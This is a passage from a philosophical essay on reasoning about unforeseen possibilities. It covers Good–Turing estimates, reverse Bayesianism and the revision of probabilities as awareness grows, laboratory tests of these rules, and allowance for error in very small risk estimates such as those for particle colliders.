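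De Canson seems to be right about the prior when people have relevant experience, such as knowing the giver's tastes or the history of physics. Her examples help less with likelihoods. If the man picks up the parcel and finds it surprisingly heavy, he would need to know how heavy books of unknown genres tend to be, and he can't learn that from his friend's fondness for experiments. She could rightly answer that it is also hard to say how some named hypotheses bear on the evidence, but with a named hypothesis he at least knows what he would have to find out.

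### Estimating the reserve from past surprises

Where experience takes the form of repeated observations, there is a simple way to estimate how much probability to reserve. Suppose a collector has caught 100 beetles in a wood, and 12 of them belong to species of which she has caught only one. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next beetle belongs to a species she hasn't caught before at about

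(types seen exactly once) / (total observations) = 12 / 100 = 0.12

We can see why by shuffling the 100 beetles into a random order. The last one is new only if none of the other 99 belongs to its species, so it must be one of the 12 singletons. If every order is equally likely, the chance of that is 12 in 100. The collector then assumes that beetle 101 is about as likely to be new as beetle 100 was.

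The algebra gives the same result without assuming anything about how many species live in the wood. Let pᵢ be the frequency of species i. The chance that species i first appears on catch n + 1 is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that this catch is a new species is the sum of these terms over all species. The expected number of species caught exactly once in n + 1 catches is (n + 1) times the same sum. Dividing that number by n + 1 gives the chance of a new species. The collector has only n catches, so her estimate is slightly too high on average.

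The 12 per cent covers all the missing species together. There may be twenty of them or two thousand, and the estimate doesn't show how to divide the probability among them.

Statisticians have also asked what someone should believe about novelty at every stage, starting before the first observation. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, builds on a rule that Sandy Zabell derived in 1997. A person who can't name any of the species can still describe patterns such as "the third beetle was the same kind as the first". Zabell's main assumption is that only the sizes of the groups matter and not their order. For three beetles, "two alike, then a different one" must be exactly as probable as "two different ones, then another like the first". He also assumed that the probability of a novelty depends only on how many observations and how many novelties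 there have been, and that the probability of a known type depends only on its own count and the number of observations. The rule that follows is

P(next is new) = (α × K + θ) / (T + θ)

P(next is known type j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where T is the number of observations so far, K the number of different types among them, and nⱼ the number of times type j has turned up. The parameter θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the outset, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the extent to which past novelties make her expect more.

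If the collector's 100 beetles belong to 30 species and she uses α = 0.4 and θ = 1, the chance that the next beetle is a new species is (12 + 1) / 101, or about 13 per cent, close to the Good–Turing figure. The chance that it belongs to a species she has seen 20 times is 19.6 / 101, or about 19 per cent. Lowering α to 0 while keeping θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The chance of a new species then falls to 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent, however many species the 100 beetles belong to.

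Schipper's own contribution is to identify which patterns of preference between bets correspond to these rules, so an observer could work out a person's α and θ from the bets she accepts. This shows that she can hold an ordinary belief, with a definite probability, that the next thing will be new, even if she can't imagine what it would be, but it doesn't show which α and θ she ought to have.

With few observations, the estimated probability of seeing a new type depends almost entirely on the choice of rule and parameters. After a single observation, the Good–Turing estimate is always 1, because the only type observed has been seen exactly once. Zabell's rule with α = 0 gives θ / (1 + θ), which is about 1 per cent if θ is 0.01 and 99 per cent if θ is 99. Someone estimating the probability that the true theory of gravity is one nobody has proposed can't collect a large sample of such theories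 to reduce this dependence.

Cases in between require a judgement about what counts as the same kind of draw. The conservationist could look up earlier releases of insects against weeds. If 4 out of 50 had a kind of outcome that no other release had, she could reserve 8 per cent for unrecorded kinds of outcome. This assumes that her moth resembles a random draw from the same series, and that the records distinguish outcomes at a level that matters to her. If the records list every damaged plant species separately, more outcomes will appear only once than if they list only "damage to native plants". Both counts can be correct, but they estimate different things.

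The estimate also fails when somebody can invent new kinds of claim. Suppose a listener has heard 100 claims from strangers, 12 of them of a kind she has heard only once. A storyteller then tells her 50 stories, each about the Operator of a different dimension. She now has 62 singletons out of 150 claims, and the estimate rises from 12 to 41 per cent. The listener may well be right to expect another new kind of claim if the storyteller goes on talking, but she has learned nothing about how often reality turns out to be something she hadn't thought of, which is what the reserve is for. To estimate that, she would have to count surprises that actually happened, because the storyteller can't add to those by telling more stories.

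### What an unknown outcome is worth

Even a well-supported probability of 8 per cent can't be used in an expected value calculation until the outcome has a value. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) sets out a model in which unknown outcomes have a value too, and illustrates it with a choice between two sea routes from Spain to India: the familiar one round the Cape of Good Hope and an untried one to the west. The traveller can think of two outcomes, arriving safely and sinking, and she adds a third called "none of the above".

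In this model, a state of the world specifies what each route would lead to. With two routes and three outcomes, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and in four of them both routes lead to outcomes she can describe. If she later discovers a new outcome, such as landing on an unknown continent, it gets its own name. There are then four outcomes and 16 states, nine of which she can fully describe. "None of the above" remains as an outcome for whatever is still unknown.

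Economists usually infer people's values from their choices between bets, and someone must be able to settle those bets. A bet that promises an unknown outcome can't be settled in a state where only familiar things happen. But a person can promise to deliver whatever new thing turns up, if one does, and others can decide how much they prefer that promise to a familiar prize. Karni and Vierø prove that if such preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, they determine both a probability for the states with unknown outcomes and a single value for the unknown. This value is high for people who are excited about the unknown and low for those who fear it.

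The traveller's attitude to the unknown can decide which route she takes. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 100, drowning 0 and an unknown outcome u. The familiar route round the Cape has a 70 per cent chance of a safe arrival and a 30 per cent chance of drowning, so its expected value is 70. The western route has a 50 per cent chance of a safe arrival, a 10 per cent chance of drowning and a 40 per cent chance of an unknown outcome, so its expected value is 50 + 0.4u. She should go west if u is more than 50. If she would rather take a 50 per cent chance of reaching India and a 50 per cent chance of drowning than face the unknown, she should go round the Cape.

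In this model, the probability reserved for "none of the above" can also rise after a discovery, whereas Earman's shaving can only reduce it. Karni and Vierø point out that after a discovery people may feel that less remains to be found, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or that more remains, as when relativity or the structure of DNA opened up new questions. In either case, the ratios among the probabilities of the states that the traveller could already fully describe have to stay the same.

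The model is incomplete as a guide to decisions. An observer could use it to infer u, the value of the unknown, from the choices of someone who already knows what she prefers. But a traveller who is still deciding needs u first, and the model permits any value consistent with her other preferences. This single number must also cover every outcome from finding a rich new continent to dying slowly of scurvy. If she has no evidence about which outcome is more likely in the western ocean, u reflects only her temperament.

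### When unknown effects cancel

Many people would leave the unknown out of the decision altogether, on the grounds that it may as easily be good as bad. This resembles the argument that a stranger's story cancels against its mirror image, except that here nobody has told either story. Let D be the advantage of one act over another if one of the named hypotheses is true, U the difference between the acts' values if none of them is, and τ again the probability of the catch-all. The overall advantage is

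(1 − τ) × D + τ × U

If unknown effects cancel, U is zero. The decision then depends only on D, and nobody needs to estimate τ.

In some cases it is reasonable to assume that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Typing QWERTYUIOP, for instance, is no more likely to cause a distant disaster than to prevent one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose 2016 paper *Cluelessness* is central to this debate, accepts this for simple cases but not for complex ones, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, affects the size of later generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. Being unaware of possibilities makes such cases harder, since the deciding consideration may be one that nobody has thought of.

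One response is to represent the person's beliefs by a range of probabilities and values, and to call one act better than another only if it is better throughout the range. Before her colleague mentioned pests, the conservationist's named hypotheses gave releasing the moth an advantage of 8.9 over carrying on as before. Suppose she sets τ at 5 per cent and thinks U could reasonably be anything from −300 to 300. The overall advantage of releasing the moth is then between −6.5 and 23.5. On this view neither act is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus for releasing the moth would make that the better act, but a bonus of 1 only raises the lower end of the range to −5.5, which is still negative.

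Opponents can object that, on this view, hardly any act would be better than any other, because almost every act has unknown effects and U could be enormous over a long enough future. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A more damaging objection is that the limits of −300 and 300 are as made up as a single number would be, and the verdict depends on them. If U can't be lower than −100, releasing the moth is better throughout the range.

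The cancellation view has the opposite weakness, since it treats a lack of evidence about U as evidence that U is zero. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn which situations are likely to bring surprises even though they can't predict what the surprises will be. Their examples include solar radiation management, a proposal to counter global warming by altering how much sunlight the planet absorbs. Even its supporters admit that scientists can't yet predict the consequences of using it worldwide. The chance of an unknown outcome is presumably higher for this than for insulating houses, so there is no reason to expect the unknown effects of the two to match.

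A greater chance of surprises doesn't determine whether U is positive or negative. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. The people deciding didn't consider the effect of either choice on the climate, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. In the conservationist's case, it seems reasonable to expect U to be negative, because insects introduced to eat weeds can breed and spread beyond anyone's control, while workers who pull up cactus by hand can stop if something goes wrong.

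She may not need to know how negative. If she takes τ to be 8 per cent from her records of earlier releases, releasing the moth remains the better choice unless the unknown outcomes are on average more than about 102 worse than those of carrying on. The pest her colleague later described, at −40, is well short of that. She can rely on this threshold because she can roughly estimate a limit to the harm a moth can do to plants. Without such a limit, she could not tell which choice was better even if τ were very small.

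## Revising old probabilities when a new hypothesis appears

Once somebody names a previously unknown possibility, it needs a probability. A person who had kept some probability in reserve can take it from there, as de Canson recommends. Otherwise, she must take it from the hypotheses she already knew, and she needs a way to decide how much each should lose.

Ordinary conditioning can't tell her. When she learns that A is true, her new probability for any hypothesis B is

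P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and both numbers on the right come from her earlier probabilities. A hypothesis that wasn't on her list has none, and, as with general relativity, starting it at 0 would keep it there.

Conditioning works well for removing possibilities. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines someone wondering about the politics of her friend Jan. She assigns a probability of 3/12 to Jan's being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. When she learns that Jan isn't a conservative, she moves to 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Liberal is still one and a half times as probable as centrist.

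### Keeping the ratios

Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013, runs this process backwards. Where conditioning removes a possibility and leaves the ratios among the survivors alone, reverse Bayesianism adds one and leaves the ratios among the old ones alone. If P is the person's probability before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then for any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B that both had some probability,

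P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a doctor assigns probability 0.6 to an infection and 0.4 to an allergy. A colleague then mentions a side effect of a new drug that the doctor had never heard of, and she gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old hypotheses, so the infection gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the allergy gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later learns that the patient never took the drug, conditioning brings her back to 0.6 and 0.4.

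The rule can apply only to hypotheses like these, not to their negations. If it also fixed the ratio between "infection" and "not an infection", the infection would have to stay at 0.6 and therefore the allergy at 0.4, leaving no probability for the side effect.

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2. The doctor could have chosen 0.02 or 0.9 and still kept the ratio. A listener who thinks the mugger is nine times as likely to be a swindler as a joker can give the mugger's story about the Seventh Dimension one chance in a million or one in 10³⁰ without changing that ratio. If the mugger offers to save a trillion lives, the expected number saved is a million with the first probability and far less than one with the second, so the naive calculation depends almost entirely on a number that the rule leaves open.

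The conservationist's decision about her moth is similar. If the pest hypothesis gets probability p and the old outcomes keep their ratio of 9 to 1, the expected value of releasing the moth is 8.9 × (1 − p) − 40p, which reaches zero when p is about 18.2 per cent. If p came entirely from the probability of success, the threshold would be 17.8 per cent. If as much of p as possible came from the probability of failure, the threshold would be 20 per cent. Her decision therefore depends much more on p than on whether the old ratio is preserved.

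### Splitting a possibility or adding one

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a filmgoer deciding whether to go to the local cinema, which shows one foreign film each evening. She knows the film will be French or German and assumes it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then she realizes that her French and German are poor, so she should also consider whether the dialogue is hard or easy, which splits each possibility in two. This is refinement, because every film she can now imagine falls under a description she already had. If it occurs to her instead that the film could be a drama, she has to add possibilities that weren't on her list, which is expansion.

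In his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Bradley kept the ratios between old probabilities fixed in both refinement and expansion. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping their ratios means keeping their probabilities. If "French thriller" had 0.2, the hard and easy versions share that 0.2. In an expansion, all the old probabilities shrink by the same factor. Both results seem right at first, since it is hard to see why the thought that the film might be a drama should raise the probability that it is French relative to the probability that it is German.

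### When the new possibility favours an old one

Problems arise when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. In Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, when the filmgoer thinks about the difficulty of the language, she remembers that the owner is rather simple-minded, so she expects easy dialogue. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than it did before.

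Suppose, for example, that she started with a probability of 0.5 for a thriller and 0.5 for a comedy. She now gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.8, and thinks that 70 per cent of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, compared with 30 per cent of films with hard dialogue. Her probability for a thriller should then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. To stay at 0.5, as the rule requires, she would have to think hard dialogue is as likely as easy dialogue despite what she knows about the owner, or give up her view about which films have easy dialogue.

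A defender of the rule can say that she was reasoning badly before, because she knew about the owner all along and so should already have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most, but not all, of what she needed for this inference, because she had never considered that a film's language can make it easy or hard. That seems right, since it would be strange to blame her for not using a distinction she hadn't drawn.

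Another defence divides the change into two stages. In the first, she becomes aware of the distinction and keeps her old ratios. In the second, she revises her probabilities for easy and hard dialogue, which changes the ratios. The arithmetic works. If she begins with even odds on easy and hard dialogue, her probability for a thriller stays at 0.5, and when she raises her probability for easy dialogue to 0.8, her probability for a thriller rises to 0.62. But she learns nothing about the owner or the film between the stages that would justify going from 0.5 to 0.8. Steele and Stefánsson call the second stage "an odd, spontaneous learning event". The defence also means that no change of ratio could count against the rule, because any change could be assigned to the second stage.

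Their example of an expansion is a man who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and aren't merely good friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had never considered. He now thinks an affair is much less probable, relative to friendship, than he did before.

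Here the rule's defenders have a better answer, because whether the ratio changes depends on what "friendship" means. Suppose he gave 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to friendship, and he now gives 0.6 to the party. If "friendship" meant "they are friends and met for one of the reasons I had thought of", he can keep the old ratio of 4 to 1, with 0.32 for the affair and 0.08 for those reasons. But people planning a party for him are friends too, so friendship in the ordinary sense now has a probability of 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68, about twice that of an affair.

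Steele and Stefánsson think it is ad hoc to say that the man's old hypothesis was really about friends who meet for familiar reasons. He wondered whether the two were friends, and he is still wondering the same thing. They accept that the rule may be defensible in the models it was meant for, which are built so that new possibilities are incompatible with the old ones. To use it elsewhere, a person has to know which of her old descriptions it applies to.

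### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) argues that a person cannot learn this from the form of her probabilities. In one example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. In the morning you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant.

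If the rule applies to all these hypotheses, the landlord and "a tenant" must stay equally likely. One of them is singing, so each keeps probability 0.5. The landlord and Bob must also stay equally likely, so Bob keeps 0.5 as well, which leaves probability zero for the new possibility that the other tenant is singing. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. If each of the three people gets probability 1/3, a tenant is twice as likely as the landlord to be singing.

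Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give 0.5 to the lion's landing face up. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Your starting probabilities were the same as those of the morning in the flat, with heads in place of the landlord, tails in place of "a tenant" and the lion in place of Bob. But if you responded in the same way, and gave a third each to heads, the lion and Stonehenge, you would think a fair coin twice as likely to land tails as heads. Here you should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and take Stonehenge's probability from the lion's.

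So a rule that considers only the probabilities and the logical relations between the hypotheses gets at least one of these cases wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, Steele and Stefánsson proposed keeping the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses if both were incompatible with the new one. That works for the flat, but for the coin it keeps the probability of heads equal to that of the lion, so giving Stonehenge any probability makes tails more likely than heads.

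In the published version of their paper, Steele and Stefánsson consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires only that the old probabilities stay the same on the assumption that the old list was complete. After the doctor hears about the side effect, the infection should still have probability 0.6 if she assumes that the cause is an infection or an allergy. In a refinement, however, the old list was complete, so the principle forbids any change, and the cinema example counts against it. The principle also fails for the coin. Assuming that the coin lands with heads or the lion up excludes some tosses that land tails, so on that assumption heads should be slightly more likely than the lion. Heads should be 0.5 on a different assumption, that this particular coin has a lion on it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person can violate the principle in an expansion.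 The coin example suggests that she can, at least if learning about Stonehenge counts as an expansion.

### What prompted the thought

Mahtani thinks the examples differ because people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he is another tenant. If you are visiting for the first time and the place looks like communal housing, you will be mildly interested. If you have stayed in this cosy flat many times and nobody has ever mentioned a third person, you will be astonished. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference in your surprise must come from something else in your state of mind. She suggests that you may already have had a probability for the other tenant, in the sense that you were disposed to bet or react in certain ways if the subject came up.

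On this account, becoming aware of something can be ordinary learning, because whatever brought it to mind may be evidence. Suppose your hidden probabilities were 0.45 for the landlord, 0.45 for Bob and 0.1 for another tenant. You then notice something unfamiliar about the voice, which is nine times as probable if the singer is the other tenant as it is if the singer is the landlord or Bob. Bayes' rule gives 0.25 to the landlord, 0.25 to Bob and 0.5 to the other tenant. With the coin, you might see a different ten pence piece with Stonehenge on it. That makes Stonehenge more probable and the lion less probable, but the engraving on another coin is no evidence about how this one lands, so heads stays at 0.5. Conditioning gives the sensible answer in both cases, without a special rule for awareness growth.

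The kind of event that brought the new hypothesis to mind also matters. Hearing a strange voice is evidence of a strange singer, because it is more likely if there is one. A remark is evidence for what it claims only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false, and that depends on their reasons for making it.

Sometimes a possibility occurs to someone without any prompt. If their probabilities then change, there is no evidence to which Bayes' rule can be applied, and Mahtani admits that she has only hinted at an explanation. She points out that the difficulty is general. For example, a philosopher who has thought about three claims for years may suddenly see how they are related and change her mind about one of them without learning a new fact or becoming aware of a new claim.

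Her proposal works best where people have relevant experience. A visitor knows roughly how many people live in various kinds of flats, so the visitor's surprise is a fair guide to what she believed beforehand. Her reaction to an Operator of the Seventh Dimension would be a much worse guide, for the same reason that imagining a burning sky doesn't reveal someone's prior.

### When the old probabilities lose their authority

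Pettigrew also rejects reverse Bayesianism, but he doesn't assume that people had hidden probabilities. In another of his examples, someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals, and moves to a quarter for each of the four positions, which raises "liberal" from a third to a half. This breaks the rule, but she can explain that she divided her probability equally because she had no information, that she still has none, and that she would have divided it this way if she had known about all four positions from the start.

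This example is less convincing than the one about the other tenant. Classical liberals and ordoliberals look like subdivisions of one position, and it isn't obvious that splitting a category should make Jan more likely to belong to it. Pettigrew replies that levels of classification in politics are a matter of politics and are little evidence of how many people hold each view. But then a longer list is also little evidence of those numbers. If someone divided liberals into ten kinds, the same reasoning would make Jan a liberal with probability 10/12. The mechanics made a similar judgement when splitting a branch of their fault tree made its faults seem more important. Pettigrew claims only that moving to a quarter each is permissible, which is easier to defend than claiming that it is required.

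He reaches this permissive view by asking whether the standard arguments for conditioning still apply when a person's awareness grows rather than her evidence. One argument is that she should plan how to respond to each thing she might learn, and that the plan with the best expected results is to condition. She can't make such a plan for a particular new possibility, because considering it would already make her aware of it. Her old probabilities also don't cover the ways her awareness might grow, so she can't use them to calculate which plan is best. This argument therefore doesn't limit how she responds when her awareness grows.

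Another argument requires her present probabilities to be a weighted average of those she might adopt later, since otherwise a bookmaker could sell her bets now and later that together are certain to lose her money. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to Jan being on the left and 1/2 to Jan being on the right. She could plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if she learns a way to subdivide the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she learns a way to subdivide the right. This plan meets the requirement, because the average is still 1/2, but it is bizarre. She could make almost any change look acceptable by inventing a balancing change in response to some other discovery.

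The only kind of argument that gives a strict answer has the person use her old probabilities to judge which new ones would be most accurate. On the usual measures of accuracy, anyone with coherent probabilities expects her own to be the most accurate, so in a refinement with no new evidence she should keep her old probabilities unchanged. In an expansion the argument gives no answer, because her old probabilities don't cover all the possibilities.

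Pettigrew accepts this argument, but only for someone who still regards her old probabilities as a good guide. He assumes that the same evidence can permit several sets of probabilities, and that hers had authority for her simply because she saw the world through them. A new possibility can make her stop seeing the world that way. This typically happens when she realises that if she had known of the possibility from the start, she would have begun with different probabilities, and her evidence would have led her to different ones now. She can then choose new priors over the expanded set of possibilities and condition them on everything she has learned.

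The flat and coin examples fit this account well. If you had known from the start that there might be a second tenant, you would have divided your probability among three people. If you had known about Stonehenge, you would still have given 0.5 to heads, because that number came from the coin's being fair, not the pictures on it. A new hypothesis usually affects only related beliefs. Someone who discovers a new political position may rethink what she believes about Jan's politics, but has no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

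Sceptical hypotheses can undermine more of a person's old probabilities. Pettigrew says that people who first hear that the external world might be an illusion, or that it might have come into existence five minutes ago, may stop trusting any of their previous beliefs. The mugger's story could have a similar effect on a listener who had never considered that she might be living in a simulation. But losing confidence in her old probabilities wouldn't give her a reason to assign the Operator a high probability. She would be free to choose any new priors, including one that gives him one chance in 10³⁰. Pettigrew doesn't think there are norms for when people should stop relying on their old probabilities, so his account mostly describes how they come to start again and offers less guidance on whether they should.

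He does give a reason why the new hypothesis should get a probability above zero. Take the person who gives a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative, and who then hears that Jan might be a leftist. At her old probabilities, she would pay £1 for a bet on each of the three old hypotheses that pays £3 if that hypothesis is true. If Jan fits any of them, she gets her £3 back. If Jan is a leftist, she loses all of it. She has no chance of a gain to offset that risk, so she should lower her old probabilities. But any reduction that leaves them totalling less than 1 would do, so this argument doesn't settle how much probability the new hypothesis should get.

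### Do people keep the ratios?

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested the rule in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn. It contained 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190, but the participants weren't told how many balls there were. They estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed them a ball with a new prize on it, and poured the contents into the first urn. The participants then estimated the probabilities again. Truthful answers gave them the best chance of earning money.

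The second urn held 15 balls, so the true proportions of the original two prizes fell from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, with 0.2 for the new prize, as in the doctor's diagnosis. Some participants had heard that the first urn contained only two prizes, while the rest had heard that new prizes might be added. In each group, the new prize had a low value (15) for some participants and a high value (375) for others.

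The ratio between the probabilities of the two old prizes hardly changed on average. It was 0.67 in the urn, and the average change in each of the four groups was between −0.04 and 0.02. The data were about 7 to 16 times as probable if the average change was zero as under the alternative Becker and colleagues compared it with. Another test found a very small systematic shift in one group, which had been warned about new prizes and then saw a high one.

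Individual responses varied a good deal around the averages. Of the 343 participants whose ratios could be compared, only 68 kept theirs exactly the same, while 153 moved it in one direction and 122 in the other. Most of the changes were small. Participants seem to have had no general tendency to favour one old prize over the other, but most did not follow the rule exactly.

It was also an easy case for the rule, because everybody could see that adding new balls can't change the ratio between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson would expect the ratio to stay the same here too, since the new prize is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. A test of their objection would need a new possibility that favours one of the old ones, like the surprise party. The published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), comes closer to such a test. It reports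 that participants kept the ratios when the new world contained elements of the old one, but eventually abandoned their old model for a different one when a complete change of regime was possible.

In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick each drew 30 marbles, one at a time with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles whose colours the participants didn't know. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen, and also how many there were of any other colour. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between the known colours just before and just after a new one appeared, and found no significant change in any of nine tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of this stability may be due to a button that filled in the previous estimate, since many participants left their old numbers as they were.

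Participants were less consistent about the new colour. Suppose a participant estimates that 20 marbles are of "any other colour" and then draws a green one. Green was one of those other colours, so her estimates for green and for the colours still unseen should add up to 20, unless the draw changes her estimate of the total. In the experiment they added up to more, by about 25 per cent when the second colour appeared in the first urn and by more than 100 per cent when the fourth did. Some increase is reasonable, because drawing a green marble is evidence for a larger total. But a single draw should change estimates less as the sample grows, and the excess was larger for colours that appeared later. Becker and colleagues attribute it largely to unpacking, the effect Tversky and Koehler found when they spelled out causes of death. The participants kept the known colours in proportion to one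 another, but lowered their estimates for all of them too much to make room for the new one.

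## Allowing for errors in one's own estimate

Someone with a complete list of hypotheses can still give one of them a badly wrong probability by relying on a false theory or misplacing a decimal point. She can't fully account for such mistakes within the calculation itself, so she has to allow for them separately. If the probability is very small, she can adjust it by taking into account the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. She can move a rough estimate of value towards the average of similar cases, which is called shrinkage.

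### When the argument may be unsound

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the hypothesis that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

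P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Say the reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their analysis and got one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the reader's probability would fall by only a tenth of one per cent.

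The correction matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If the report's estimate had been 10 per cent, the same chance of a flaw would leave the total between 9.99 and 10.09 per cent, whatever the probability given a flaw. The correction also matters little when the stakes are low, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could just as well make an estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers probabilities that are extremely close to 1. They also apply this correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about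 one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work to roughly estimate P(not A). Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

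Arithmetic is only one source of error. The background theory may be false, or the model that applies the theory to the case may leave something out. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and slips in the calculation are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

With illustrative values of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.995, the argument has a 1.6 per cent chance of failing somewhere. Each kind of failure has happened. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece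 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

These error rates must be used carefully, because most rounding errors don't overturn a conclusion. If a reader counts every slip as a flaw, P(not A) is high, but P(X given not A) should be low, since most slips don't affect anyone's safety. If she counts only mistakes that destroy the argument, P(not A) is lower and P(X given not A) should be higher. She will exaggerate the risk if she combines the error rate for all slips with the disaster rate for mistakes that destroy the argument.

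### The particle colliders

The main case in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many of them more energetic, and these have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis of this kind put the probability of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

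The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case, which had overlooked the fact that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Any observers would find their own planet intact, whether such disasters were rare or they had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues stress that the experts had missed a serious gap in their argument. But the corrected limit was lower than the earlier one, so the argument's conclusion survived.

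Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each a backup for the one before. Black holes as small as the LHC might make should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If they did lose it quickly, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that we still observe.

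Backup arguments help a lot if they fail independently. Three arguments that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing would then have a one in a million chance of all failing. But if there is a one in ten thousand chance that they share a false assumption and all fail together, the chance of total failure is at least that high, however many similar arguments there are.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough for such a number to matter, because even a one-in-10²⁰ chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs would be more than 10²⁰ times larger.

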